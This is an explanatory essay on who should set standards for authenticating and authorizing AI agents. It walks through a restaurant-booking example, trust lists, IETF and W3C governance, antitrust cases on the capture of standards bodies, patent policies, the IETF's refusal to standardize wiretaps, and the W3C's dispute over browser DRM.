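# Who should set the standards that identify and authorize AI agents

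## What agent control protocols do and how standards are made

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to act for a person or an organization, such as by browsing, buying things or calling other programs. Much of this happens on computers owned by others, who have to decide whether to let the agent in. A control protocol is a shared set of technical rules for that decision. It covers how an agent proves whose it is, how it shows what it may do, and how a website or another company's system allows, limits or refuses it. Several organizations are writing such protocols, and whoever sets the rules partly decides which agents can work and for whom.

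AI agent traffic is growing fast, though apparently from a small base. *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026) cites a count by the network company Cloudflare showing that daily requests from AI agents rose by more than 1,700% in the year to September 2026. On the network of DataDome, a security firm, AI made up 1.7% of all requests in June. HUMAN Security found that only 2.3% of agent visits were to checkout and payment pages. Le Hegaret warns that these numbers come from the vendors' own networks, that each vendor sees different traffic, and that the data under-represent Asia-Pacific. All three vendors also sell tools for controlling bots.

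### Booking a table, step by step

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, published a blog post called *Agentic AI communications* (2026) in which a visitor to Shenzhen asks an agent to find a restaurant and then book it. The agent has to deal with a second agent, run by a booking service such as OpenTable. The booking needs the visitor's credentials, the card company may run its own check, and the visitor should confirm any payment. The post leaves open how each step should work. With the tools engineers mostly use today, the booking would go roughly as follows.

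The company that runs the visitor's agent holds a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Its servers use the private key to sign the agent's request. The booking service fetches the public key and checks the signature against it. If they match, the request came from that company's agent. This process is authentication, which means proving that a party is who it says it is. An IETF group called Web Bot Auth is working on this step for automated programs that visit websites (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). The signature doesn't show whether the agent is welcome or whether any diner sent it.

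The booking service then sends the diner to an authorization server, a separate system that issues permits. She logs in there, sees what the agent is asking for, and agrees to one table on Friday with a deposit up to some limit. The server then gives the agent a token, a short-lived digital permit signed with the server's own key. The diner has now delegated, meaning she has given another party limited authority to act for her, without sharing her password. OAuth, the standard behind "allow this app to use your account" screens, works this way. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats OAuth as the main route for consumer agents.

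South reports that agents commonly impersonate their users instead. If an agent logs in with the diner's password, the booking service can't tell the two apart and will record that she chose the non-refundable table. South wants the permit to name both the person and the agent. The rival designs of 2026 differ on how a token should do that and on what happens when one agent passes the job to another.

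The agent then uses the token to request the table. The booking service checks that the token is genuine and current and that the booking falls within its limits. This step is called authorization, which means deciding whether an identified party may take a particular action. South uses a distinction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) between the component that makes the decision and the component that intercepts the request and enforces the decision. Different companies can run these two components.

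The last step is paying the deposit. The card issuer sends a prompt to the diner's phone, and the agent waits while she either approves the payment or drops the plan because the only free table is two weeks too late. Three other parties can also stop the booking. The authorization server can withhold or cancel the token, the card issuer can block the payment, and the booking service can refuse the agent even when every signature and token is valid.

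Some details of this account are contested or unfinished. In *agent identity standardisation efforts*, a LessWrong post, a security specialist who works closely with Microsoft's identity team argues that an agent should never hold or pass on the keys it would need to log in elsewhere, because any service that handles credentials for others becomes a massive target. The specialist also thinks that ordinary OAuth consent usually grants an agent more access than it needs. South's main worry is that OAuth works well when one company controls the agent, the login and the tools, but much less well when the work crosses between companies, as the Shenzhen dinner does with at least three.

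### Who keeps the list

Suppose engineers finish the specification for signing requests, the document that describes how the protocol works. Anyone can download it, and nobody charges for the patents (a large assumption, given the history of patent rules in standards bodies). A two-person firm builds a dinner agent that signs every request exactly as the specification requires.

The booking service still has to choose which keys to accept. It doesn't want to vet thousands of agents, so it leaves the choice to the security company that already filters its traffic. That company keeps a trust list, which is the set of parties or keys that a verifier accepts, together with the rules for adding and removing them. The small firm isn't on the list, so its agent gets an error page even though its signature is valid. If the same security company filters traffic for most booking sites, it decides which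 agents can book dinner on most of them, without violating or changing the open specification. Better authentication even makes this easier, because a list of accepted agents only works if the agents can be reliably identified.

Trust lists exist because open registration is easy to abuse. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications to outside tools, relied for a time on a method that let any program register itself with a server and receive credentials. According to South, this produced many anonymous clients with no link to any accountable person, and it let anyone swamp a server with mass registrations. A restaurant booking service that worked this way would soon fill up with bots hoarding tables. Somebody will therefore probably keep a trust list, and the dispute is over who keeps it and under what rules.

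The software and hardware that implement the specification can also be open or closed. Besides a valid key, the booking service might demand an attestation, a signed statement from a device maker or other issuer that the client has some property, such as unmodified software. The two-person firm would then need a device whose maker will vouch for it, and perhaps a certificate from a testing laboratory. The long dispute over browser DRM at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, concerned an open specification that worked with closed components of this sort.

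Different bodies can govern the specification, the list and the certification, and one of them may have nobody in charge. Flanagan describes a related case, the IETF's AI Preferences group, which is designing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content. The group's task excludes enforcing those preferences, authenticating crawlers, and checking whether an AI system respected the publisher's wishes.

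### Capture and legitimacy

Capture is control of a standards process by a few interests for their own benefit. The presence of many engineers from large companies is weak evidence of capture, because those companies employ many of the people who understand the subject, and a protocol that none of them implements will not be widely used. Better evidence would be a rule that helps the participating companies at the expense of people who had no real chance to stop it.

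A decision is legitimate when the people bound by it, including those who opposed it, have reason to accept it. A process can avoid capture and still lack legitimacy. For example, competent and disinterested engineers might write an excellent booking protocol without consulting restaurant owners, who learn of it only when their software stops working.

When judging a standards body, it helps to ask who may take part, who decides, who can appeal, and who bears the cost. A body often does well on some of these and poorly on others. For example, a process may be open to everyone but require firms to pay for their own certification, which is a much heavier burden for a two-person firm than for a large competitor.

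### The IETF: no members and no votes

Anyone can join an IETF mailing list, submit a proposal or speak at a meeting. Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* how a body without members makes decisions. The chair of a group looks for unanswered objections rather than counting supporters. If a few people point out that a protocol will clog the network and nobody replies, there is no consensus, even if a hundred others are ready to publish it. If the group has examined the objection and found that the trade-off is worth it, the chair can declare "rough consensus" even though the objector still disagrees. At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an idea, partly so that nobody mistakes the result for a vote.

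Resnick also works through an attempt at capture. An engineer loses an argument over an algorithm and recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company, to write in support of it. The chair asks each of them for a technical reason, gets no answer, and may declare rough consensus against the hundred. This defends against packed meetings but relies heavily on the chair's judgement. Anyone can appeal, but Resnick concedes that an appeals body would find such a case incredibly difficult to sort out. Resnick wrote the document because more and more IETF decisions were "indistinguishable from voting". Asking for technical reasons also does little to offset the subtler advantage of a company that pays five engineers to write proposals all year and so has no need to pack meetings.

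Those proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit and that lapse after six months unless renewed. Hood (2026), the sole author of a draft for an agent protocol called AGTP, posted it in April with an expiry date of 19 October. The IETF's name on a draft therefore means very little. To get further, a draft normally needs a working group, a team with a charter that fixes its task. The slides for the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* show a draft at this stage, with its backers hoping to join an existing group, form a new one, or win sponsorship from an area director, one of the IETF's senior managers. The area directors make up the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which seeks public comment on proposed charters before it decides on them, as in the IETF's *WG Review* notice for a group on authenticated transfer.

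Before the IETF charters a group, it often holds a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session, which the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* page describes as an initial discussion of a topic. Some BoFs only survey a topic, like the March 2026 session described in the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*. Others test whether to form a group. Neither kind is used to design solutions. For example, the agenda on the IETF site for a November 2026 session on auditing rules out presentations of draft solutions.

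A BoF on agent communication protocols in Vienna on 23 July 2026 shows how hard IETF poll results can be to interpret. The attendance list has 368 names. According to the draft minutes (IETF, 2026), 154 people wanted a working group with the proposed charter and 51 did not, but 124 said the initial scope was wrong and only 38 said it was correct. While 137 were willing to write or review drafts, only 42 were willing to implement the protocols, even though the IETF prides itself on "running code". The polls were not binding, and the chairs took the questions back to the mailing list. The eight presenters came from five large companies (Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba), while the critics were outspoken and had a wide range of affiliations.

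### The W3C: members, objections and a council

Organizations pay to join the W3C under a membership agreement, and each has one representative on the Advisory Committee, which oversees the W3C's work (W3C Process Document, 2023). Members review the charters of new groups, but the staff, known as the Team, strongly influence which charters reach them. Representatives can ask for work on a charter to begin, and the Team may decline a request it finds immature or out of scope, according to PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates*.

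The W3C also aims for consensus, but it gives dissent a more formal route. A person who cannot accept a decision files a Formal Objection, and the Team tries to broker a settlement. If that fails, the Team writes a report with both positions and refers the case to the W3C Council. The Council sustains or overrules the objection, by vote if it has to, and publishes its reasons along with the names of those who took part. (The Council is fairly new. During the DRM dispute, objections went to a single Director.)

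The W3C's guidance requires objectors to explain their objections, not just say that something "is bad for privacy", and they should bring evidence. The W3C also asks the Council to remember that objections often come from people with little presence in the group that made the decision. These instructions are in tension, because an objector such as an association of small restaurants lacks the staff to prepare a case. The Council's independence is also limited. Most of its seats belong to the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group, and member organizations elect nearly all of the first and a majority of the second under the W3C's (2020) rules.

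### Foundations and government agencies

A foundation is a member-funded organization that hosts open-source projects and their specifications. Usually, a governing board controls the budget and admits projects, while the maintainers, engineers with the authority to change a project's files, decide what goes into the specification. The companies that pay the most tend to hold seats on the board. Outsiders can propose changes in public, but they often can't appeal if the maintainers say no. An open licence lets them copy the text and start a rival version, but this helps little if every booking service keeps using the original.

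Standards can change quickly under this arrangement. MCP now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. According to the foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, the version of 28 July 2026 dropped the session, the running connection that a client and a server used to set up first. Five days earlier, proponents at the Vienna BoF had argued for a new session layer for agents. One participant asked how the two efforts would fit together, and supporters answered that their layer would sit elsewhere and do a different job. That may be true, but the chairs had already acknowledged in their slides, on the IETF site, that the group could coordinate with the work on MCP but not direct it.

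A government agency draws its authority from law. Usually, a legislature gives it a mandate, the agency publishes a draft rule and takes public comments, and an official decides without needing consensus. People who lose can go to court. The rule binds even companies that took no part in making it, which a standards body or a foundation cannot achieve by publishing a document. Many agencies also issue nonbinding guidance. NIST cannot order a booking service to do anything, and South adopted NIST's distinction between deciding and enforcing because it was useful. Such guidance can become a requirement for suppliers when governments write it into their purchasing contracts. Binding rules also stop at borders. A rule made in Washington might cover the company that runs the diner's agent, but probably not the restaurant in Shenzhen.

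## Patents, capture and enforcement in standards bodies before 2012

Private standards can also gain the force of law. Few legislators can write a boiler code or an electrical code, so they adopt one published by a private association, and insurers and inspectors reject products that don't meet it. A manufacturer who controls such a code can shut out a competitor. The US Supreme Court decided two such cases in the 1980s.

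### The boiler letter

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) had over 90,000 members and published a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. The code required every heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a dry boiler can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 a newcomer, Hydrolevel, won an important McDonnell & Miller customer with a version that included a time delay.

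According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), John James was both a vice president of McDonnell & Miller and vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. The letter went out under the name of another McDonnell & Miller vice president. ASME's staff forwarded it to Hardin, as it did with all such letters, and Hardin wrote the reply. He treated the reply as "unofficial", which let him avoid showing it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it on ASME stationery without checking it. The reply warned that a delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level, though an appeals court later pointed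 out that a device mounted high enough would be safe even with a delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

The code itself had not changed. When Hydrolevel complained, the full committee conceded in 1972 that the code didn't prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the first letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Hydrolevel still struggled to sell its device. ASME opened an investigation in 1974, after a newspaper story, and concluded that its officials had acted properly. It never discovered that James had helped write the original question, which became known only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel then sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

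The Court held ASME liable for antitrust violations by officials who appeared to act with its authority, whether or not ASME approved of their actions or stood to gain from them. The majority reasoned that only ASME could police its own committees, and that a defence of ignorance would give it a reason not to look. Three dissenting justices replied that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed it to triple damages. That is a real burden for a body that relies on volunteers. The majority left some room for honest decisions, noting that this case didn't involve a good-faith interpretation with reasonable support in health or safety.

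### 230 new members

The steel industry had earlier used the same tactic as Resnick's engineer, who recruits a hundred people to win an argument at the IETF. In 1980 the National Electrical Code, published by the National Fire Protection Association, allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, asked the association to allow plastic too. One of the association's expert panels agreed, and the proposal went to the annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present could adopt it.

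Allied Tube, the largest U.S. producer of steel conduit, met with other steel companies and agreed to pack the association's meeting. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Allied Tube supplied 155 of them, including the wife of a national sales director. The steel companies paid over $100,000 for memberships, registration and attendance. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition. Plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390, and without the recruits it would probably have won by more than two to one.

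Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel companies had circumvented the rules without violating them, and denied the appeal. A jury later agreed that the companies had broken no rule, and found that Allied Tube had acted partly on a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. There was some scientific basis for the worry that burning plastic would give off toxic fumes in high-rise buildings. The jury nevertheless found that Allied Tube had subverted the process, and it awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples.

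Allied Tube argued that it had merely lobbied. American antitrust law generally protects companies that ask the government for laws that hurt their competitors, and so many states copied the electrical code that influencing the association was the best way to influence the law. The Court accepted that this argument had "some force" but rejected it by seven votes to two. The association was not a legislature, and many of its members had a financial interest in the outcome. Allied Tube had also organized the vote that made the decision, which went beyond persuading an independent decision-maker. Complying with a standards body's rules is also no defence if those rules don't prevent interested members from biasing the result.

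The holding is narrow. It covers a party that has an economic interest and exercises decision-making power over a product standard in an association of market participants, and it removes that party's immunity only for the standard's effects in the marketplace. The Court didn't spell out when such conduct breaks the law. Calkins (1988), in *Developments in Antitrust and the First Amendment*, thought the decision created new uncertainties but offered hope of clearing up some old ones.

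Many ways of influencing a standard remain lawful. The steel companies could still have lobbied the states directly, run a publicity campaign against plastic, or argued their evidence before the association. A company that wins because it can pay for more proposals than its rivals is therefore probably acting lawfully. Courts are also slow. Hydrolevel waited eleven years from the letter to the Supreme Court's decision, and Indian Head waited eight years from the vote. By then the association had already approved plastic conduit, in 1984 for buildings of fewer than three stories and in 1987 for all buildings.

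### How the W3C gave up royalties

A company can influence a standard without packing a meeting if it owns a patent on something every implementation has to do. Suppose a specification for booking agents requires a method of signing requests that one firm has patented. Anyone who follows the specification infringes the patent, so lawyers call the part of the patent that covers the method an essential patent claim. The firm can charge for permission or sue.

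The early web developed almost entirely without patent licences. By 1999, when the W3C began work on a patent policy, it expected that to change. *W3C Patent Policy Framework* (Herman, Peterson and colleagues, 2001) proposed that each new working group choose between two modes. In a royalty-free group, holders of essential patents would license them for free. In a RAND group, they could charge "reasonable and non-discriminatory" fees. Four of the framework's six authors worked for Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard, Philips and Apple.

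Herman and colleagues describe a disagreement within the group. Some members thought patents were a normal sign of a maturing industry. They argued that telephone and electronics companies had flourished on standards that carried royalties, that those industries were now moving onto the web, and that firms that paid for research wanted a return on it. Other members thought the web was far too decentralized for this model and that even reasonable fees would slow it down.

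The public had about six weeks to comment, which the draft described as the only opportunity. Few people seem to have noticed at first. Campaigners then urged readers to write in, as Warner did in *W3C and the Promotion of Fee-based Standards for the Web*. The W3C extended the deadline to 11 October, and thousands of emails arrived. W3C's *Public Issues for Patent Policy Framework of 20010816* (2001) sorts them by theme. Many writers said that fees would hurt open-source developers, small companies and poorer countries, and would split the web into free and paid parts. Others complained that the working group had no open-source members and worked in private. There were also form letters, some support for royalties, and messages from people who thought they would have to pay to use the web.

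The argument about open source was the hardest to answer. Anyone may copy and change an open-source program, so its author can't count the copies and usually has no income to pay a fee on each one. A fee that is modest for Microsoft can therefore exclude a volunteer, even if both face the same terms.

In February 2002 the W3C published a new draft without the RAND option. According to *World Wide Web Consortium Releases New Draft of Patent Policy* (2002), the W3C had also invited open-source representatives into the working group and begun publishing minutes. Many members still wanted a way to use technology available only for a fee, and the final policy includes a narrow one. Tim Berners-Lee, the W3C's director, approved that policy in May 2003, and the 2004 version differs only in administrative details.

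The companies' own interests contributed to the outsiders' apparent victory over a group of patent holders. In W3C's *World Wide Web Consortium Approves Patent Policy* (2003), Berners-Lee describes royalty-free standards as a business decision by members who expected to gain more from a web that everyone could build on. In Computerworld's *W3C seeks royalty-free standards*, Daniel Weitzner, who chaired the patent group, described what happened when one vendor demanded a royalty for its technology in P3P, a standard for machine-readable privacy policies. Many people lost interest in working on the standard because the money would go to a single company.

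### What a W3C participant promises

The W3C had previously expected its standards to be free to implement, but had not required anyone to license patents (W3C, 2003). Under the W3C (2004) policy, an organization that joins a working group agrees to license every essential patent claim it owns to anyone in the world for as long as the patent lasts. It remains bound after it leaves the group, at least for the drafts published before it left.

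The licence must be free of royalties and other payments. The patent owner may require the licensee to license its own essential claims in return, and may suspend the licence if the licensee sues it over patents essential to any W3C standard. The owner may not further restrict what the licensee does.

A company has 150 days from the first public draft to name the specific patent claims it will not license, and it can do so without leaving the group. It gets another, shorter period if later drafts add new material. A company that resigns within 90 days of the first public draft has no obligation to license its patents. A participant that doesn't object in time agrees to license its patents, so it can't wait until everyone has built the standard and then assert one.

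If an essential claim turns out not to be free, the W3C sets up a Patent Advisory Group, which can tell the engineers to design around the patent, recommend dropping the work, or, if all else fails, propose including the patented technology anyway. That last option needs consensus in the advisory group, public comment, a review by the members and the director's approval. Weitzner expected it to require "nearly unanimous support".

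A company that stays out of the working group promises nothing, even if it is a W3C member, so a patent holder can avoid the promise by not joining. The promise also covers only patent claims that an implementer can't avoid infringing when following the binding parts of the standard. For example, if a standard specifies a socket but leaves the plug to others, the promise doesn't cover patents on the plug.

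### The IETF asks for disclosure

The IETF's patent rule, BCP 79, requires participants to disclose patents but doesn't require them to license anything for free. Some of the people who wrote to the W3C in 2001 nevertheless cited the IETF as a royalty-free model. The edition of BCP 79 in force in 2012 was *Intellectual Property Rights in IETF Technology* (Bradner, 2005). A revision with the same title (Bradner and Contreras, 2017) kept the basic approach.

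Under the revised text, participants in a discussion must disclose any patent they know of that they or their employers hold and that they believe covers the technology. They don't have to search for patents, but an employer can't avoid the rule by withholding information about its patents from an engineer. The IETF takes no view on whether a patent is valid. It may ask the owner for a written assurance about licences, and it publishes the answer, but a refusal doesn't by itself block the standard. The working group considers the patent along with other factors and can decide to use the technology despite it.

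Bradner and Contreras justify the IETF's policy as a way to give engineers as much information as possible, as early as possible, while respecting patent holders' rights. The policy lets the IETF adopt a patented design that is much better than the free alternative. It also suits a body without members, since an engineer who emails a mailing list usually has no power to give away an employer's patents. The W3C can ask an organization to give away its patents because the organization itself signs up for each working group.

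Implementers may learn that a patent exists without learning what it will cost them. The IETF doesn't judge whether licence terms are fair. It presumes they are reasonable if two unrelated parties have implemented the specification, though anyone may challenge this. The presumption seems weak for small developers, because the two parties could be large companies with patents to trade.

### Refusing to design for wiretaps

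In 1999 the IETF had to decide whether to build a means of control, wiretapping, into its standards. Telephone companies had long helped the police with wiretaps, often because the law required it, and some telephone standards bodies had added interception features to their specifications. As calls moved onto the internet, participants in an IETF group working on phone switches asked whether they should do the same.

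The IETF's leaders invited everyone to discuss the wiretapping feature. Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list on it, and 29 people spoke in a later debate at a full meeting in Washington. Opinions ranged from the view that governments have no right to wiretap to the view that somebody would build the feature anyway, so the people who understood the technology should do it. Before the debate, the IETF had asked whether leaving the job to another organization would weaken its control over its own standards. In a show of hands after the debate, few supported the feature and many opposed it, but a sizable part of the room abstained.

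The answer, which the IETF (2000) published as RFC 2804, was no. Its memo gives mainly practical reasons:

- Wiretap laws differ between countries, so an international body is the wrong place to design for them.
- An interception feature makes a protocol more complicated, and complicated protocols tend to have more security holes.
- The feature has to work without the sender noticing, so the system can't promise privacy to anyone, even when nobody is using the wiretap.
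- Existing network tools can already intercept unencrypted traffic, and the IETF saw no engineering solution for traffic that users encrypt properly.

The IETF explicitly declined to call wiretapping wrong, because its participants disagreed about the morality and a protocol can't detect whether a particular tap is lawful or just. This made its refusal to build wiretapping into its protocols easier to accept for people who thought some wiretaps were justified, since they could still agree that the feature would make everyone's calls less secure.

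The refusal didn't stop interception, and the IETF never expected it to. The IETF encouraged companies to publish their wiretap designs so that others could find the flaws. Cisco published its design in the IETF's own document series in 2004, with a note in which the steering group explained that such designs belonged to vendors and were not a subject for IETF standards. Police forces could still get wiretaps, but vendors couldn't present them as an internet standard.

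### Licensed keys and robustness rules

Film studios wanted to control what a player could do with a film after someone had bought it. Neither the IETF nor the W3C ran this digital rights management (DRM) through the DVD era. The studios worked with electronics and computer companies, which scrambled DVDs with a system called CSS and set up the DVD Copy Control Association to license it. Each disc carries many locked copies of its decryption key. A licensed manufacturer receives a player key that opens one of them, and a player without a key can't legitimately show the film.

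A similar scheme, HDCP, protects the link between a player or computer and a screen. The two devices use secret keys to check that both are licensed, and the sender checks the screen against a list of revoked devices before transmitting. An Intel subsidiary, Digital Content Protection, issues the keys. Anyone can download the HDCP specification, but the keys come only with a signed licence, so the company that grants the licences also controls which devices are trusted.

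The licences for such systems came with "robustness rules", which specified how well a product must resist tampering, including by its owner. Under HDCP's rules, for example, a manufacturer must build the product so that nobody can defeat the protection with a screwdriver, a soldering iron or a debugger. The studios wanted this because once one badly protected player leaks its key, anyone can copy films and pass them on, and the other manufacturers' precautions no longer help much.

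An open-source player can't ordinarily meet rules like these, because its licence lets users change the program, for example to save the film to disk. Companies licensed closed-source DVD players for Linux, but a volunteer who wanted to publish the source code of a working player didn't have that option, whatever the licence cost.

In 1999 programmers worked out how CSS operated and released DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs. The studios could fight it without a patent because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 had made it illegal in the United States to break the access controls on copyrighted works or to distribute tools for doing so. The European Union adopted a similar rule in 2001. A federal judge in New York barred the hacker magazine *2600* from posting DeCSS and rejected the argument that Linux programmers needed it to build a player. When HDCP's master key leaked in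 2010, anyone with enough skill could generate working keys without a licence. Intel confirmed the leak and said it could take legal action against anyone who used the key to build a device.

The W3C's patent policy would not have protected such a person. It stops a patent owner from adding extra conditions to a patent licence, but the owner can still sue under a different law. BCP 79, by Bradner and Contreras, has the same gap because it defines intellectual property rights as patents, utility models and similar rights. The subject barely came up in 2001, when the W3C's sorted list of public comments included one message under "Concern for DRM and content control". RFC 2804 was a precedent for refusing to standardize a control feature, but it dealt with secret interception by third parties and applied only to the IETF.

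In 2012 a programmer who implemented a W3C standard could count on free patent licences from the companies that wrote it, except for any claims they had openly excluded. Neither body had a rule covering a company that licensed its patents for free and then used copyright law to stop the same programmer. That year the W3C received a proposal for a standard way to connect browsers to DRM modules.

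## The W3C's dispute over browser DRM, 2012 to 2017

Engineers from Microsoft, Google and Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) to the W3C on 21 February 2012. HTML, the language of web pages, could play video but had no DRM, and many film companies wouldn't put their films on the web without it. Streaming services therefore asked viewers to install browser plug-ins, such as Adobe Flash or Microsoft Silverlight, which had their own DRM. EME would replace the plug-ins with standard commands that let a web page use a DRM module in the browser.

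### How a browser plays a protected film

A second version of the standard is now in draft, but W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions* (2026) adds only two features to the 2017 version, and the basic steps are the same. When a subscriber presses play, the following happens:

1. The page starts to load the film, which the service has encrypted in a format that several DRM systems can read. The file's outer wrapper is unencrypted and usually identifies the keys that the film needs. When the browser finds this information, it passes it to the page. The W3C specified this step.
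2. The page picks a DRM system that the browser supports and opens a key session, a channel for exchanging messages with the content decryption module (CDM), the component that will unlock the film. It gives the CDM the information from the wrapper. The W3C specified these commands.
3. The CDM writes a licence request and hands it to the page. The W3C specified the handover but left the contents of the request to each DRM company.
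4. The page sends the request to a licence server, which decides whether to grant a licence. The server might check that the subscriber has paid and that it trusts this particular CDM. The W3C left out the server and its criteria.
5. The server sends back a licence with the keys and perhaps some conditions, such as an expiry date. The page passes it to the CDM. The W3C specified the command for this but not the form of a commercial licence.
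6. The CDM decrypts the film, unless the licence has expired or the cable to the screen lacks the required protection. The W3C left the workings of the CDM to its maker.

The W3C did put some limits on the CDM. Under the W3C (2015) draft, for example, the CDM could not contact the network directly, so its messages had to go through the browser. But a browser company still had to get a CDM from somebody, and the commercial ones were closed software with licence terms.

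One system, Clear Key, was fully open, and every browser with EME had to include it. With Clear Key, the server sends the key in readable form, so the viewer can read it too. In 2016 the W3C's *HTML Media Extensions to continue work* called it the only fully interoperable system for EME, but said it might not satisfy film distributors. A volunteer could therefore implement the W3C's entire specification and still be unable to play a film from Netflix.

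### The decision to take up the work

Hickson (2012), who edited the HTML specification, called the proposal unethical on the day it arrived and added that it wouldn't provide robust protection anyway. Three days later another browser developer, Henri Sivonen, raised an objection that recurred for the next five years. In a message that Pritchard (2012) quotes, he argued that a specification that leaves out the protection system can't deliver the interoperability and fair competition people expect from a royalty-free standard.

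The first formal dispute was about whether the HTML group was allowed to work on EME. In February 2013, the W3C's staff said it was, because the group's charter covered commands for handling media (Le Hegaret, 2013). They said this wasn't an endorsement of EME's design, though they did want "premium content" on the web. A new draft charter then explicitly listed the playback of protected content.

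The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that had taken part in the W3C as an invited expert, became a full member in May 2013 to challenge DRM. Its first act as a member was to file a formal objection, according to The Register's *EFF files objections with W3C decrying addition of DRM to HTML5* (2013).

In that objection, EFF distinguished access control, which the web already had, from usage control. A password controls who can see a film, while usage control restricts what those people can then do with it on their own computers, so it rules out open-source players, as the DVD licences had. It also means a streaming service authenticates the browser as well as the subscriber, much as a booking service might demand an attestation from a dinner agent. Before EME, anyone could read the published standards and build a browser that worked with the whole web.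 EFF warned that with EME, a developer would also have to negotiate with other companies and accept limits on what the browser could do.

EFF also doubted that the studios would stay off the web without DRM. A studio lobbyist had warned that companies would withhold valuable programmes from digital television unless it included a copying control called the broadcast flag. Television went digital without the flag, and the companies supplied the programmes anyway. The record companies had made a similar threat before they started to sell unprotected MP3 files. These precedents are useful, but the film companies had a stronger position because they could already reach web viewers through plug-ins and apps.

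On 30 September 2013 the W3C's Director, Tim Berners-Lee, approved the charter, which included protected playback. Le Hegaret (2013) reported five formal objections, four about an unrelated experiment with document licences and only one about DRM. Two days later the group's chairs ruled that the new charter had settled any objections about scope (Cotton, 2013). When many members objected in 2017, the W3C could answer that it had made the basic decision years before.

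Berners-Lee defended the decision that October in W3C's *On Encrypted Video and the Open Web*. He wrote that no user likes DRM, but that if films had to have it, the W3C was a better place to discuss it than a private meeting. He also asked what web developers could demand in return for working on something so onerous, a question EFF answered two years later.

### Section 1201 and EFF's covenant

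The W3C's patent policy didn't stop companies in the working group from suing people under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the law behind the DeCSS case. Section 1201 bans breaking digital locks, and section 1203 lets an injured party sue. Someone who breaks a lock for a purpose that copyright law allows can still be liable. EFF pointed out that the lock's maker may find it easier to sue than a studio does, because a studio generally has to show that the break affected its own works.

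EFF's first concern was for security researchers. Lawyers for copyright owners had argued, sometimes successfully, that the law also covers publishing a flaw, since that helps other people break the lock. EFF collected testimony from US Copyright Office hearings, where witnesses sought an exemption from the law. One witness, Jay Radcliffe, was a security consultant with diabetes. On a lawyer's advice, he had not tested several models of insulin pump, and he injected insulin by hand rather than trust an untested one. Most of EFF's examples concerned medical devices, cars and voting machines. EFF based its prediction that EME would lead to lawsuits on its lawyers' experience with such legal threats.

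Another concern was that DRM would obstruct accessibility tools. Flashing images can cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. Volunteers can't check every film on Netflix for them, but a simple program could scan the films and add warnings. It would have to bypass the DRM to do so, as would programs that generate subtitles or spoken descriptions.

The last group was competitors. Doctorow (2016), EFF's representative at the W3C, used the example of pop-up advertisements, which browsers had largely ended by blocking them. If websites had been able to demand a legally protected certificate from every browser, they could have refused to serve any browser with a pop-up blocker, and a company that built a way around the refusal would have broken the law.

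In late 2015 EFF offered to drop its opposition to EME in exchange for a covenant, which it modelled on the patent policy. Everyone who took part in a W3C group working on DRM, or on a substantial component of it, would promise never to sue under section 1203 or similar foreign laws over:

- the circumvention of any implementation of the specification;
- the publication of an implementation that doesn't comply with it;
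- the disclosure of a vulnerability in the specification or an implementation.

Under the covenant, companies could still sue for copyright infringement. Doctorow wrote that EFF had analysed 46 major court decisions involving anti-circumvention claims and that the covenant would not have prevented any of them.

EFF later described the covenant as barring anti-circumvention claims unless the company also had another ground for suing, but the text EFF published contains no such exception. If someone had released a program for copying films from EME, as *2600* had posted DeCSS, a studio that had signed the covenant would have had to rely on ordinary copyright law, even if the program's main use was piracy. That gave the studios a serious reason to refuse. But the exception would not have been hard to add, and the W3C said that its members considered a different version from the public one, so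 the text they rejected may have included it.

### Why the covenant failed

The working group's charter was due to expire on 31 March 2016, and EFF objected to extending it without the covenant. The W3C set up a task force that worked for several months, and members exchanged hundreds of emails. In a blog post that year, the W3C reported that a large majority of members wanted neither the covenant as written nor a slightly different version from Yandex, the Russian search company and a fellow member. In early April the W3C extended the charter until the end of September.

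According to Doctorow, Berners-Lee had considered three options. He could make the covenant a condition of the new charter, let the group continue but refuse to publish EME until it agreed on a covenant, or let it continue without one. He chose the last. Doctorow then proposed the second option to the working group, whose chair, Paul Cotton of Microsoft, refused to discuss it because a covenant was outside the group's charter. The W3C defended Cotton's refusal as a correct reading of the rules. It suggested a new interest group on technology and policy, which EFF dismissed as a discussion forum that would report too late to affect EME.

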